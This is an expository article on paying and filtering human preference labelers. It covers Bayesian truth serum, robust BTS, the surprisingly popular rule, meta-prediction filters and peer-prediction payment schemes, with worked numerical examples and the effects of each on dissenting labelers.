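Bayesian truth serum requires labelers to have a common prior, which is doubtful when their values differ. The developer doesn't need to know that prior, which was Prelec's advance over methods that required the payer to know it.

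Bayesian truth serum assumes that two labelers who prefer B draw the same conclusion about how common B is, and that a labeler who prefers A draws a different one. Suppose B is a response that lists ways to discipline a pet. One labeler prefers it because they grew up with working dogs, and another because they dislike refusals. They may make quite different predictions about how many people agree with them. Mytsyk and colleagues recount that Prelec himself warned that people gain less from honesty when they give the same answer for different reasons.

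He gave the same warning about public information. If labelers have all seen a reliable poll showing that 30% prefer B, they will all predict 30%. Both answers then score ln 1 = 0, so an honest answer scores no higher than a dishonest one. A developer who uses BTS should therefore not show labelers a running tally.

**Labelers who care only about their expected score.** Cvitanić and colleagues state that their model treats reporting as costless and leaves out any reason to lie. A labeler would have a reason to lie if they wanted the AI system to adopt a particular policy on pets, or if they feared losing the job for disagreeing too often.

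### Small groups and robust BTS

The large-group assumption is a serious problem for preference data, since even MultiPref and HelpSteer2 have no more than five labelers per comparison.

*A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Small Populations* (Witkowski and Parkes, 2014) gives an example in which BTS fails with three people. Adapted to a choice between responses A and B, everyone starts out believing there is a 70% chance that 80% of people prefer A and a 30% chance that only 10% do. A labeler who prefers A then expects 76% of the others to choose A, while one who prefers B expects 34% to. With three labelers, someone who prefers A scores −0.450 on average by reporting honestly and +0.298 by claiming to prefer B. In a very large group with the same prior, an honest report scores +0.19 and the false one −0.24.

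The failure comes from having too little data. Prelec's formula for finite groups leaves out the person being scored and the person they are compared with, so only one answer remains. The formula also smooths the result to avoid shares of zero, so the measured share of A can only be 1/3 or 2/3. Both are below the 76% that labelers who prefer A predict.

Witkowski and Parkes's alternative, robust BTS, asks the same two questions but scores them differently:

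1. Pick two other labelers, a reference and a peer.
2. Take the share $y$ that the reference predicted for A. Move it up if the labeler being scored chose A and down if they chose B. The size of the move is $y$ or $1 - y$, whichever is smaller.
3. Treat the result, $y'$, as a forecast of the peer's answer. It earns $2y' - y'^2$ if the peer chose A and $1 - y'^2$ if the peer chose B.
4. Score the labeler's own prediction by the same formula and add the two scores.

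Suppose the reference preferred B and predicted 34% for A. If the labeler chose A, the forecast rises to 68%. If the peer also chose A, that forecast scores 0.90.

The formula in step 3 is the quadratic scoring rule. Under this rule, the expected loss from a forecast is the square of its distance from what the labeler believes, so a labeler wants the moved forecast to be close to their own belief. If a labeler who prefers A also knew the reference's opinion, they would believe the share is above $y$, because they would have one more piece of evidence for A. Moving the forecast up therefore always brings it closer to their belief than moving it down. The reverse is true for a labeler who prefers B. This argument does not depend on the size of the group, and Witkowski and Parkes prove that honesty is the unique best response with any three or more labelers. In their three-person example, an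 honest labeler earns an average information score of 0.79, while a labeler who lies earns 0.66.

Robust BTS scores always fall between 0 and 2, so nobody owes money, and the method can score predictions of 0% or 100%. However, it handles only two answers, which rules out a "tie" button. *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals* (Radanovic and Faltings, 2013) extends it to more than two. Their follow-up, *Incentives for Truthful Information Elicitation of Continuous Signals* (2014), drops some assumptions about how people update their beliefs. It also allows continuous opinions when the prior is smooth, so it would suit ratings on a 100-point scale.

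Robust BTS also loses some protection against collusion. If everyone clicks A and predicts 100%, each labeler earns the maximum of 2, compared with about 1.6 for an honest labeler who prefers A in the three-person example. For groups of four or more, Witkowski and Parkes suggest that the developer leave out one labeler at random, score the others, and give the one left out whatever remains of a fixed budget. The group's total is then the same whatever the labelers do, so they gain nothing overall by colluding.

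Opinions also vary in strength, which causes problems that adding labelers doesn't solve. One labeler may find A far better and another barely better, but both have the same two buttons. In *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025) model each impression as a number and ask whether labelers will stick to the dividing line set by the instructions. Labelers just on either side of the line have nearly the same beliefs about other people, so the difference in beliefs that makes honest answers score higher disappears. When impressions follow a bell curve, the only stable dividing line under robust BTS is the median, with half the labelers on each side. If 70% of labelers lean toward A, those who lean only slightly that way would gain by clicking B. Over many such comparisons, the recorded split would drift toward 50 to 50 and exaggerate the disagreement.

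The two versions also gave different results when Mytsyk and colleagues used them to train a small language model. For each true-or-false question, they sampled 64 responses, each with an answer and a prediction, and scored them as if they came from 64 people. After training on the original BTS score, the model changed its answer under pressure from a user 4% of the time, down from 23%. Robust BTS produced no significant reduction. Mytsyk and colleagues suspect that the extra reward for rare answers explains the difference, but robust BTS scores are also much noisier, since each depends on only two other responses.

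### BTS scores for a 70 to 30 split

Suppose 100 labelers judge the pet comparison. The 70 who choose A predict that 25% of labelers will choose B, and the 30 who choose B predict 40%. The geometric mean of the predictions for B is 0.40^0.3 × 0.25^0.7 = 0.288, a little below the actual 30%. For A it is 0.60^0.3 × 0.75^0.7 = 0.701, a little above the actual 70%.

| Answer | Information score | Prediction score | Total at $\alpha = 1$ |
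|---|---|---|---|
| B (30 labelers) | +0.041 | −0.022 | +0.020 |
| A (70 labelers) | −0.002 | −0.006 | −0.008 |

The dissenters do slightly better than the majority, even though their predictions are worse. On these numbers, Robust BTS gives the two sides almost equal information scores, 0.69 for B and 0.70 for A, averaged over the choice of reference and peer.

But BTS doesn't protect dissenters on every comparison. In the earlier group that thought it equally likely that 70% or 30% of people prefer A, the same vote would count against them. Labelers who prefer B predict 58% for B, and the others predict 42%. Both groups overestimate B's share, so B scores −0.43 and A scores +0.28. Honesty was still the best choice for the dissenters, who had good reason to think that they might be the majority. As Mytsyk and colleagues point out, the guarantee holds on average over all the ways opinion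 might have turned out, and a dishonest answer can score higher on a particular item. Dissenters who lose points on several comparisons in a row may therefore doubt the guarantee.

### Careless labels and honest mistakes

Prelec's theorem shows that honest reporting is a best response when everyone else is honest, but it does not guarantee that labelers read carefully or that their answers are correct.

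In the 70 to 30 example with scores of +0.041 and −0.002, someone who flips a coin gets an average information score of +0.02, which is more than a labeler gets for reading both responses and honestly preferring A. A developer looking at one comparison can't identify the coin flipper, because everyone who clicks B gets the same information score.

Over many comparisons, careless labelers do score lower than honest ones. If either 60% or 80% of people prefer A on each comparison, as in the earlier example, an honest reader averages an information score of about +0.02 per comparison and a random clicker about −0.03. Scores vary so much between comparisons that it would take around 80 comparisons for the random clicker's average to fall two standard errors below the reader's.

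A shrewder labeler would click A every time without reading and average about −0.01 points. Reading therefore earns only about 0.03 points more per comparison. If reading takes 50 cents' worth of the labeler's time, the developer has to pay about $15 per point to make it worthwhile. At that rate, an honest answer could earn $4 on one comparison and lose $6 on the next. Kong and Schoenebeck extend their framework to opinions that take effort to form, but the developer still has to pay enough to cover that effort.

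Honest mistakes can also receive high information scores. Suppose the 30 labelers who chose B all misread it as a list of humane training tips. Both groups think the choice is obvious, so the 30 predict that 90% will choose B, and the other 70 predict that 90% will choose A. Each group underestimates the other, which makes both answers more common than predicted. B gets an information score of +0.44, and A gets +0.41. Under the theory, the misreaders' reports are still honest. Only their prediction scores look unusual, at −1.03 compared with −0.15 for the majority.

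A high total also doesn't show that a labeler is right about the subject of the question. Cvitanić and colleagues give the example of a survey that asks economists whether inflation will be high this year. The economists who best estimate how many of their peers will predict high inflation are not necessarily the best at predicting inflation. Similarly, a labeler who is good at judging public opinion on pet discipline may know very little about dogs.

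## Using predictions about other labelers to find unreliable ones

The 30 labelers who mistook response B for humane training tips got high information scores but very low prediction scores, because each expected nearly everyone to agree. This suggests a second use for meta-predictions. A developer can collect them without paying for them and, after the vote, look for labelers who badly mispredicted how the others would vote.

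The method needs only one extra question per comparison, and related methods have worked fairly well on factual questions. On contested questions, though, the labelers who wrongly predict others' answers are often people who sincerely disagree with the majority.

### Why credible people should be good predictors

Radas and Prelec (2019), in *Whose data can we trust*, developed the method for market research. Companies ask people whether they would buy a new product, and some answers come from people who didn't understand the product or weren't paying attention. Radas and Prelec added one question, which asked what percentage of other people would buy it.

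In their model, the product is either good or bad. *Credible* respondents can tell which, and the others have to guess. Either kind may or may not want to buy it, since someone can see that a phone charger is well made and still not need one.

Suppose that good and bad products are equally common, half of the respondents are credible, and everybody knows the following figures:

| | Would buy if the product is good | Would buy if it is bad |
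|---|---|---|
| Credible respondents | 80% | 20% |
| Other respondents | 40% | 40% |
| Everyone | 60% | 30% |

If the product is good, the credible respondents know that 60% of people will want it. They all predict 60%, including the 20% of them who don't want it themselves, and score zero, which is a perfect prediction score. The others can't tell whether the answer will be 60% or 30%, so they predict 45% and score −0.045. If the product is bad, the credible respondents predict 30% and again score zero, while the others still predict 45% and score −0.047.

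Radas and Prelec prove (Proposition 1) that the people with the highest prediction scores are exactly the credible ones, whether the product is good or bad and whichever answer they gave. This would be ideal for a developer, because careful dissenters would pass the test. But they build most of this result into their model by assuming that anyone who understands the product also knows how everyone else will answer. In reality, a person can understand a phone charger without knowing how many people want one.

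The filtering algorithm has three steps:

1. Compute everyone's prediction score.
2. Assume that the scores come from two overlapping groups, fit a curve to each group, and calculate the probability that each person belongs to the higher-scoring one.
3. Recalculate the share who would buy, weighting each person by that probability.

Someone with a 90% probability of being credible therefore counts nine times as much as someone with a 10% probability. In the example, perfect sorting would raise the estimate for a good product from 60% to 80%.

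### Three experiments with real products

Radas and Prelec tested the filter on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The first experiment had 166 people in two groups and covered nine products, such as a biodegradable flower planter, each at three prices. For each product, one group said whether they would buy it. The other group could enter a lottery that committed the winner to buying it at that price. The share who said they would buy differed from the share who entered the lottery by 12 percentage points on average. Filtering reduced the gap to about 11 points, which was not a significant improvement. Radas and Prelec suspect that people entered the lottery too casually, because they were unlikely to win and have to pay.

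In the second and third experiments, they actually sold the products. They asked 200 people in the second and 500 in the third whether they would buy each of three products, then offered them the products later in the same survey. This time the filter helped significantly. The average gap between intentions and purchases fell from 37 points to between 27 and 29, depending on the type of curve. But even the filtered estimates were far too high. In the third experiment, 44% of people said they would buy a small Bluetooth tracker, the filter lowered this to about 34%, and 5% bought one. Some people gave up at the checkout, which required a shipping address and a check made out to the university.

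These results are weaker evidence for the filter than they look. Sales were so low that almost anything that lowered the estimates would have made them more accurate, and the filter tends to shrink the share of whichever answer is less common. In 16 of the first experiment's 27 combinations of product and price, fewer than half of people said they would buy. When Radas and Prelec fitted bell curves to the scores, the filter lowered that share in all 16.

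The tracker shows how this can go wrong. At $14, 33% of people said they would buy it and 30% entered the lottery, but the filter lowered the estimate to 17%. At $6, 82% said they would buy it and 71% entered, but the filter raised the estimate to 91%. Both times, the filter reduced the share of the less common answer and moved the estimate further from what people did. Radas and Prelec acknowledge that they couldn't check directly whether people with low scores were less informed or less attentive.

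### The surprisingly popular answer

Meta-predictions can also help a developer choose between answers instead of between people. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposes choosing the "surprisingly popular" answer, which is the one that is more popular than people predicted. Bayesian truth serum makes nearly the same comparison when it computes information scores, but this method uses it to find the true answer.

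They illustrate the rule with the false statement that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania (the capital is Harrisburg) and the true statement that Columbia is the capital of South Carolina. In their simplified model, people know how often others would say yes to each statement if it were true and if it were false, but they don't know which it is.

| | Philadelphia (false) | Columbia (true) |
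|---|---|---|
| Would say yes if the statement were true | 95% | 67% |
| Would say yes if it were false | 67% | 17% |
| Yes voters predict this share of yes votes | 86% | 50% |
| No voters predict | 71% | 25% |
| Average prediction | 81% | 42% |
| Actual yes votes | 67% | 67% |
| Surprisingly popular answer | No | Yes |

Two-thirds of people say yes to each statement, so a majority vote gets Philadelphia wrong. Asking people how sure they are doesn't help, because for both statements the yes voters are 67% sure and the no voters are 83% sure. No method that uses only votes and confidence can get both statements right, but people's predictions about how others will vote differ between the two.

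The rule works because an answer gets more votes when it is true than when it is false. People who aren't certain whether it is true predict a number in between, so on average they underestimate the votes for the true answer. Prelec and colleagues prove this for a very large group of people who reason perfectly. Real people behaved somewhat similarly on the Philadelphia question. Those who said yes thought almost everyone would agree, and those who said no expected to be in the minority.

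*A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (McCoy and Prelec, 2017) later turned the rule into a model that allows for noisy votes and predictions. The model uses both to estimate how people would have voted if each answer were true, and then how probable each answer is. If people answer many questions, it can also estimate each person's expertise.

### Where the rule beats majority vote

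Prelec and colleagues tested the rule on 490 yes-or-no items, including state capitals, trivia, skin lesions that dermatologists diagnosed, and the prices of artworks. The rule made 21% fewer errors than majority vote. McCoy and Prelec's model made 27% fewer on the same items, though the two methods usually chose the same answer.

The rule cut errors by 48% on questions about state capitals, probably because many people share the same misconception and a few know better. It cut errors by only 14% on trivia, because the average prediction on most trivia questions was close to 50% and so provided little information.

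The artworks show how much weight the rule can give to a minority. People tend to assume that an unfamiliar piece is cheap. For a piece worth $100,000, the average art professional had a 30% chance of valuing it above $30,000, but a majority did so only 10% of the time. About a quarter of the votes was enough for the surprisingly popular rule to judge a piece "expensive".

The rule works less well for forecasting. In *Does the “surprisingly popular” method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?*, Rutchick, Ross and colleagues (2020) asked people to predict the results of 216 football games, 110 US election races and 465 basketball games.

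| Who made the predictions | Majority vote correct | Surprisingly popular answer correct |
|---|---|---|
| Football: all students | 53.9% | 51.4% |
| Football: students with the best quiz scores | 59.0% | 60.2% |
| Elections: everyone | 79.1% | 80.0% |
| Elections: people who called themselves extremely knowledgeable | 77.3% | 71.8% |
| Elections: people with the best quiz scores | 79.6% | 82.7% |
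| Basketball: mostly knowledgeable fans | 65.9% | 67.3% |

The rule did slightly better among people who had shown their knowledge on a quiz, and worse among people who only claimed to have it. It also did worse than majority vote in the earlier football study that Rutchick and colleagues set out to replicate. Most of these differences are only a few games or races, so they are weak evidence. In simulations by Prelec and colleagues with 50 questions and 30 people, the rule's advantage was statistically significant only about 40% of the time.

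A simpler question may work better than asking for percentages. In *Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior*, Kong, Li and colleagues (2021) asked people for their own answer and for an answer that others might give. In one puzzle, people had to work out how many times a circle revolves as it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. The correct answer is 4, but 134 people said 3 and only 16 said 4. People who work out the right answer can often guess the common mistake, while people who make the mistake rarely think of the right answer. Kong and colleagues used this asymmetry to rank the answers. The top-ranked answer was right on 134 of 152 questions, compared with 116 for the most popular answer.

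The predictions may help less with finding unreliable people than these results suggest. McCoy and Prelec's estimates of expertise correlated at 0.79 with people's actual accuracy, while a model that used only people's answers across many questions reached 0.74. But that model needed "true" and "false" to have a consistent meaning across questions, and it broke down on several datasets when McCoy and Prelec reversed half of the questions. This matters for preference data, where the labels A and B are assigned to responses arbitrarily.

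### Contested questions have no correct answer to find

On the Philadelphia question, the two possible worlds differ in a fact about Pennsylvania, and each vote is evidence about that fact. On the pet comparison, the possible worlds differ only in how many people prefer each response. If B is surprisingly popular, the developer learns that more people want a direct answer than labelers expected, which is useful but doesn't make B the better response.

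The rule gives odd results when applied literally. In the earlier 70 to 30 example, labelers who chose A predicted 25% for B, and those who chose B predicted 40%. The average prediction is 29.5%, just below the actual 30%, so the rule picks B. If the labelers who chose A had predicted 27% instead, the average would have been 30.9% and the rule would have picked A, even though everyone's views on hitting dogs were the same.

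Prelec and colleagues asked people whether they liked each artwork and how many others would like it, but they tested the rule only on the prices, which they could check. They still suggest that panels could use it to judge artistic merit. Radas and Prelec suggest using their filter when people vote for political candidates, reasoning that some voters can tell whether a candidate is good. Both suggestions assume that there is one standard of merit and that some people are better at judging by it. If two critics value different things in a painting, the rule can only identify which taste is more common than people predicted.

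Kong and colleagues' approach has a similar problem. People who solve the circle puzzle understand the common mistake, but people who make the mistake don't understand the solution. On the pet comparison, people on each side may understand the other side's view.

### What the filter does to a 70 to 30 split

Suppose a developer computes prediction scores for the pet comparison, with 70 votes for A and 30 for B.

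| Labeler | Predicted share for A | Prediction score |
|---|---|---|
| Majority member who expects 25% to choose B | 75% | −0.006 |
| Dissenter who expects to be in the minority | 60% | −0.022 |
| Careless labeler who enters 50/50 | 50% | −0.082 |
| Sincere dissenter who expects 55% to choose B | 45% | −0.127 |
| Labeler who misread B and thinks the choice is obvious | 10% | −1.03 |

The filter correctly catches the labeler who misread B, but it then removes a sincere dissenter before a careless labeler who has read nothing. Any dissenter who expects to be in the majority scores worse than someone who enters 50/50. A careless labeler can score even higher by always clicking A and entering 75%, which gives them the same score as the careful majority member.

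Prelec and colleagues expect that people who find the prediction too hard will enter 50/50 or a random number. When labelers are split 50 to 50, entering 50/50 earns a perfect score of zero, so the filter ranks careless labelers who do this at the top on the most divided comparisons. When labelers are split 95 to 5, the same answer scores −0.49. A developer who wants to catch careless labelers this way should therefore use comparisons on which nearly everyone agrees.

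The filter can also remove a lot of dissent. Suppose half of the 30 dissenters predict 60% for A, the other half predict 45%, and the developer removes everyone who scores below −0.1. If all the majority members pass, the filter removes 15 dissenters, none of whom were careless, and support for B falls from 30% to 18%.

### Why sincere dissenters expect others to agree

People tend to give higher estimates of how common an opinion is when they hold it themselves. Psychologists call this the *false consensus effect*. McCoy and Prelec describe a well-known study in which researchers asked students to walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". About half agreed. Those who agreed predicted that 61% of other students would agree, while those who refused predicted that 30% would.

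The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that this isn't necessarily an error. A person's own opinion is a sample of one from the population, so it makes sense to use it as evidence of what others think. Someone who starts out thinking every possible split is equally likely, and who knows only their own opinion, should predict that two-thirds of people agree with them. The students' predictions were close to that.

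If everyone in the pet comparison reasons this way, a majority member predicts 67% for A and scores −0.003, while a dissenter who reasons just as well predicts 67% for B and scores −0.28. The filter therefore penalizes dissenters for treating their own opinion as evidence about others, even though Bayesian truth serum relies on labelers doing this.

Social bubbles make this worse. The labeler who grew up with working dogs may mostly know people who would choose B, so 55% could be a cautious estimate. Labelers in the majority live in bubbles too, but knowing mostly people who prefer A misleads them less because most labelers also prefer A.

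McCoy and Prelec also describe the opposite error, a *false uniqueness* bias, where people give too little weight to their own answer when predicting other people's answers. This bias could raise a dissenter's score, so the filter may favor dissenters who feel unusual over those who feel normal, even if both groups read equally carefully.

### Making the comparison fairer

A developer can compare each labeler's prediction with only the predictions of others who gave the same answer. *Using meta-predictions to identify experts in the crowd* (Martinie, Wilkening and Howe, 2020) provides a rationale with a model in which two people with the same private information make the same prediction about others. If the dissenters who chose B typically predict that 50% of labelers will choose it, a prediction of 55% is ordinary, but one of 90% stands out.

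This protects dissenters, but it has gaps:

- With only a few labelers per comparison, a dissenter may have nobody to be compared with.
- If everyone who chose B misread it in the same way, they will all look normal.
- Labelers can choose B for different reasons and so make different predictions.
- A careless labeler who clicks B and enters 50/50 fits in perfectly.

The developer could identify careless labelers by measuring how well each labeler's predictions track the actual votes across many comparisons, ignoring any constant overestimate. Someone who always enters 50/50 makes the same prediction whether labelers are nearly unanimous or evenly split. A dissenter surrounded by like-minded people may always overestimate support for their side, but their predictions should still rise and fall with the votes. This method would need testing on labelers known from other evidence to be careless.

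Telling labelers whose answers they are predicting should also help. A labeler who knows the others are adults from across the country has less reason to rely on what friends think. In the art studies, people made separate predictions for art professionals and MIT students, and McCoy and Prelec used only the predictions about each person's own group.

Martinie and colleagues use predictions in a way that can favor dissenters. They asked people how likely a science statement was to be true and what average probability others would give, then gave more weight to people who reported a larger gap between the two. Someone who is 95% sure and expects an average of 60% gets more weight than someone who says 60% and expects 60%. On 500 statements, this weighting outperformed simple averaging. It favors people who think they know something others don't, which suits science questions, but someone who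 prefers B over A is not reporting a probability that B is true.

Another option is to use predictions to learn about the item instead of evaluating the labelers. In *Eliciting and Learning with Soft Labels from Every Annotator*, Collins, Bhatt and Weller (2022) asked people to give probabilities for what a blurry image showed and to consider how 100 other people would respond. Models trained on answers from about six people per image performed about as well as models trained on single choices from about 51. Collins and colleagues excluded no one for inaccuracy alone, because they wanted to keep the different ways people saw the images.

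If a developer computes prediction scores on a contested question, a low score is a reason to ask the labeler to look at the comparison again before the label is discarded.

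## Peer prediction: paying labelers by comparison with other labelers

In peer prediction, the developer pays each labeler according to how their choices relate to other labelers' choices. Labelers only choose between responses and don't make meta-predictions. The hard part is rewarding them for reading the responses and answering honestly without also rewarding them for guessing what most people will say.

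### Paying for agreement

The simplest version is *output agreement*, the scheme described earlier that pays a dollar for every match. In *Stochastically Dominant Peer Prediction*, Zhang, Pennock and colleagues (2025) give the condition under which it encourages honesty. Whichever answer a labeler favors, they must expect it to be the most likely answer from others. With two responses, even people who prefer B must expect most others to prefer B. The earlier labeler, who expected only 33% of others to prefer B, could expect to earn twice as much by clicking A.

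One fix is to pay more for matching on a rare answer. The *peer truth serum* divides the payment for a match by the share of labelers expected to give that answer. In the same example, everyone initially expects 70% of labelers to choose A and 30% to choose B, so a match on A pays $1.43 and a match on B pays $3.33. A labeler who prefers B now earns an average of $1.11 by clicking B and $0.95 by clicking A. A labeler who prefers A earns an average of $1.02 by clicking A and $0.95 by clicking B.

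This works under a weaker condition, that people who prefer B expect more votes for B than people who prefer A do. Bayesian truth serum relies on the same gap. But the developer has to know the expected shares in advance, and labelers can exploit the high payment for a rare answer. If they all agree to click B without reading, each earns $3.33 every time.

### Subtracting the agreement expected by chance

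In 2013, Anirban Dasgupta and Arpita Ghosh proposed a payment that removes the reward for blind agreement by using several comparisons. A labeler earns a dollar for matching another labeler on the same comparison and loses a dollar if their answer matches the other labeler's answer to a different comparison.

Suppose every comparison pairs a refusal with a response that complies with the user's request. On 52% of comparisons two labelers both prefer the refusal, on 12% they both prefer the complying response, and on 36% they disagree. Each labeler therefore prefers the refusal 70% of the time. If the other labeler is honest, the average results per comparison are:

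| What the labeler does | Matches on the same comparison | Matches across different comparisons | Payment after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads and answers honestly | 64% | 58% | +6 cents |
| Always clicks the refusal | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Paying for agreement alone would give 70 cents to the labeler who never reads and 64 cents to the honest one. After the subtraction, only the honest labeler earns anything.

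The subtraction also helps labelers who hold the minority view. A labeler who prefers the complying response expects 40% of others to agree on that comparison (12 of 30), which is more than the 30% who prefer complying on an average comparison. On average, this labeler earns 10 cents by answering honestly and loses 10 cents by clicking the refusal.

The payments are noisy, though. An honest labeler would need about 460 comparisons before their average payment was two standard errors above zero. Using the other labelers' overall answer frequencies, instead of one randomly chosen answer, cuts that to about 230.

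In 2016, Victor Shnayder and colleagues extended the idea to more than two answers with a method called *correlated agreement*. It counts two answers as a match if they occur on the same comparison more often than they would by chance. "A is slightly better" and "A is much better" would probably match, while "A is slightly better" and "B is slightly better" would not. Honest labelers earn at least as much as they would with any other strategy, and more than they would by ignoring the responses. But if the method counts "slightly" and "much" as a match, labelers have no financial reason to distinguish them.

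### When comparisons differ in kind

The subtraction assumes that all comparisons look alike before anybody reads them. In *Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks*, Mandal, Leifer and colleagues (2016) studied a map website where this assumption failed, because users answered questions as different as whether a restaurant is noisy and whether it serves wine. In their example of three questions with different patterns of answers, honest users lose 0.02 to 0.19 points on average under correlated agreement, depending on the question, while a user who always gives the same answer gains 0.11 to 0.22.

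Preference data can have the same problem. Suppose half of the comparisons involve dangerous requests, where 90% of labelers prefer the refusal, and half involve harmless ones, where 10% do. Across the whole batch, labelers prefer the refusal half the time. A dissenter who prefers the complying response to a dangerous request, and expects 15% of others to agree, can expect to lose 35 cents by answering honestly (15 − 50 = −35) and to earn 35 cents by choosing the refusal (85 − 50 = +35), so the payment again rewards the popular answer.

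If the developer subtracts only matches with other dangerous requests, an honest labeler earns 15 − 10 = 5 cents and a lying one loses 5. Mandal and colleagues go further and calculate chance agreement separately for every question. They prove that this restores the guarantee under mild conditions, but estimating the frequencies takes many answers per question. With three to five labels on each comparison, a developer would have to group similar comparisons, and labelers might notice differences within a group that the developer missed.

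### Labelers who know more than they can report

When opinions vary in strength, robust BTS can push labelers toward an even split, as an earlier section explained. Paying them simply for agreeing with each other can instead lead them all to give the same answer, as Frongillo and colleagues show.

Suppose the instructions tell labelers to choose the refusal when a request's danger seems to be above 0.1, on a scale where the average is 0. A labeler whose impression is 0.11 should choose the refusal, but expects only 48% of the others to have an impression above the cutoff, so choosing the complying response pays slightly better. If labelers just above the cutoff do this, the cutoff in practice rises to perhaps 0.13. Labelers just above 0.13 then have the same reason to switch, and over many batches the cutoff keeps rising until nobody chooses the refusal.

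Dasgupta and Ghosh's payment prevents this collapse. When impressions follow a bell curve, the cutoff settles in the middle, with half of the labels on each side. The labels stay informative, but the developer can't choose the cutoff. If a company wanted refusals only for the most dangerous tenth of requests, its labelers would still drift toward marking half for refusal.

Frongillo and colleagues suggest asking for a finer report, such as low, medium or high danger, scoring it by correlated agreement, and then converting it to two answers. This gives the developer more cutoffs to choose from. Asking which of two responses is better also helps, provided the developer shuffles their positions. The natural dividing line then falls where the two responses seem equally good, and labelers have no shared reason to drift toward the left or right button. They could still drift toward something they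 can all recognize, such as a refusal.

### Bonus-penalty payment: one comparison against two related ones

Comparisons of several responses to the same prompt are related. If most people prefer X to Z and Z to Y, they will probably prefer X to Y. Earlier multi-item methods assume that items are independent and interchangeable, so they don't fit such comparisons. *Carrot and Stick* (Chen, Feng and Yu, 2024) uses this relationship to set labelers' payments.

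The developer needs three responses to the same prompt, X, Y and Z, and three labelers. Ana compares X with Y, Ben compares Z with Y, and Cara compares Z with X. Each choice $s$ counts as +1 if the labeler picks the first response named and −1 if they pick the second. Ana then receives:

$$\text{payment} = s_{\text{Ana}}\, s_{\text{Ben}} - s_{\text{Ana}}\, s_{\text{Cara}}$$

If Ana picks X, her payment depends on where the other two place Z:

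| Ben's choice | Cara's choice | Implied order | Ana's payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z over Y | X over Z | X, Z, Y | +2 |
| Z over Y | Z over X | Z first | 0 |
| Y over Z | X over Z | Z last | 0 |
| Y over Z | Z over X | Y, Z, X | −2 |

Ana earns the bonus when the other choices also put X above Y, and pays the penalty when they put Y above X. (Adding 2 to every payment ensures that nobody owes money.)

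Ana earns more by answering honestly because her own preference is evidence about all three responses. If she prefers X to Y, X is probably good and Y is probably weak, so she should expect Z to do better against Y than against X. Suppose the choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula, with the best response beating the middle one 70% of the time and the middle one beating the worst 70% of the time. If Ana doesn't know how the responses rank beyond her own preference, she can expect Ben to choose Z over Y 57% of the time and Cara to choose Z over X 43% of the time. On average, she earns +0.26 by answering honestly, −0.26 by lying, and nothing by flipping a coin.

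The proof needs three assumptions:

- Before reading, labelers have no reason to expect any particular response to be better.
- All labelers draw their opinions from the same source, so it doesn't matter who makes which comparison.
- If X usually beats Z and Z usually beats Y, then X beats Y more often than either of those. This is *strong stochastic transitivity*.

The Bradley-Terry formula satisfies the third condition whenever the responses differ in quality, but real choices might violate it. Suppose the best response beats the middle one 90% of the time, the middle one beats the worst 90% of the time, and the best beats the worst only 60% of the time. An honest labeler then loses 0.21 per comparison on average.

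Under these assumptions, honesty is a strict equilibrium. It also pays more than any other equilibrium in which everyone behaves the same way, except the one where everyone reverses their answers, which pays the same. Labelers who all click without reading earn zero on average. Chen, Feng and Yu also prove that this payment is unique, apart from its scale and an amount that Ana can't influence. No other payment based only on these three choices makes honesty pay whenever Ben is more likely to agree with Ana than Cara is, whichever answer Ana favors.

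Each labeler has to make only one comparison, but the developer also needs the related comparisons that complete the triangles. Collecting these multiplies the number of comparisons by at most six.

### Testing bonus-penalty payments on sushi rankings

Chen, Feng and Yu tested the formula on the SUSHI dataset, in which 5,000 people in Japan ranked ten kinds of sushi. They first chose 249 women aged 30 to 49 who had similar regional backgrounds and had taken more than five minutes to respond, because they expected this group to fit the assumptions better. For each woman, they averaged 100 payments, drawing three kinds of sushi and two other people for each payment. About 76% of the women had a positive average, compared with about 50% when the researchers replaced everyone's choices with random ones.

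The selection did not matter much. Among all 5,000 people, 78.5% had a positive average, and in the smaller groups the share ranged from 70% to 84%. This is encouraging for preference data because, even though sushi is a matter of taste, people evidently share enough taste for the formula to reward most of the honest answers.

Many of the other 21.5% were probably unlucky, rather than penalized by the formula for unusual tastes. The average payment was only 0.138, and an average of 100 payments has a standard error of about 0.14, so roughly 17% of people would finish at or below zero even if everyone had the same tastes. The experiment also can't show how payments change behavior, because the people who ranked the sushi didn't receive them.

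Chen and colleagues warn that the method may fail when preferences are highly polarized, a problem discussed in the next section. Their model also leaves out the effort labelers spend reading and any wish they have to influence the final ranking.

### The Kendall tau method: agreement on a whole ranking

The same three researchers and a new colleague later published a method for labelers who rank several responses. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, use the *Kendall tau distance*, which is the number of pairs that two rankings put in a different order. If each labeler ranks $M$ responses, and $d$ is the distance between a labeler's ranking and another labeler's, the score is:

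$$\text{score} = \sum_{\text{other labelers}} \left[\frac{M(M-1)}{2} - 2d\right]$$

Four responses make six pairs. If Ana ranks them W, X, Y, Z and Ben ranks them X, W, Y, Z, they agree on five pairs and disagree on one, so Ana scores 5 − 1 = 4 points when compared with Ben. Identical rankings would give her 6 points, and opposite rankings would give her −6.

With only two responses, the score is +1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch, which is output agreement again. It can encourage honesty here because the assumptions rule out the case where plain agreement fails, in which a labeler knows they are in the minority. The method assumes that the responses have one underlying order, that every order is equally likely before anyone reads them, and that each labeler sees the true order with some noise. It also assumes that a labeler is more likely to see a ranking with any two responses in the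 right order than the same ranking with those two swapped. Someone who prefers X to Y should therefore always expect others to agree more often than not.

The guarantee holds even if some labelers' impressions are noisier than others', which the bonus-penalty method doesn't allow. It also holds if labelers know much more than they report, as when an expert has a detailed view of every response but the form asks only for an order, the top few, or tiers of a fixed size. Labelers can also rank different subsets, as long as the developer scores each one against a single randomly chosen labeler who ranked some of the same pairs.

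Most of the payments above guarantee only that honesty gives the highest *average* score. The Kendall tau method guarantees that no lie gives a labeler a better chance than honesty does of scoring above any given threshold. This guarantee matters when a developer pays a bonus above a threshold or rehires only the top scorers. Under the peer truth serum, for example, always clicking the rare answer lowers a labeler's average but gives the best chance of the maximum payment on a given comparison, so a labeler who needs an exceptional score may do it.

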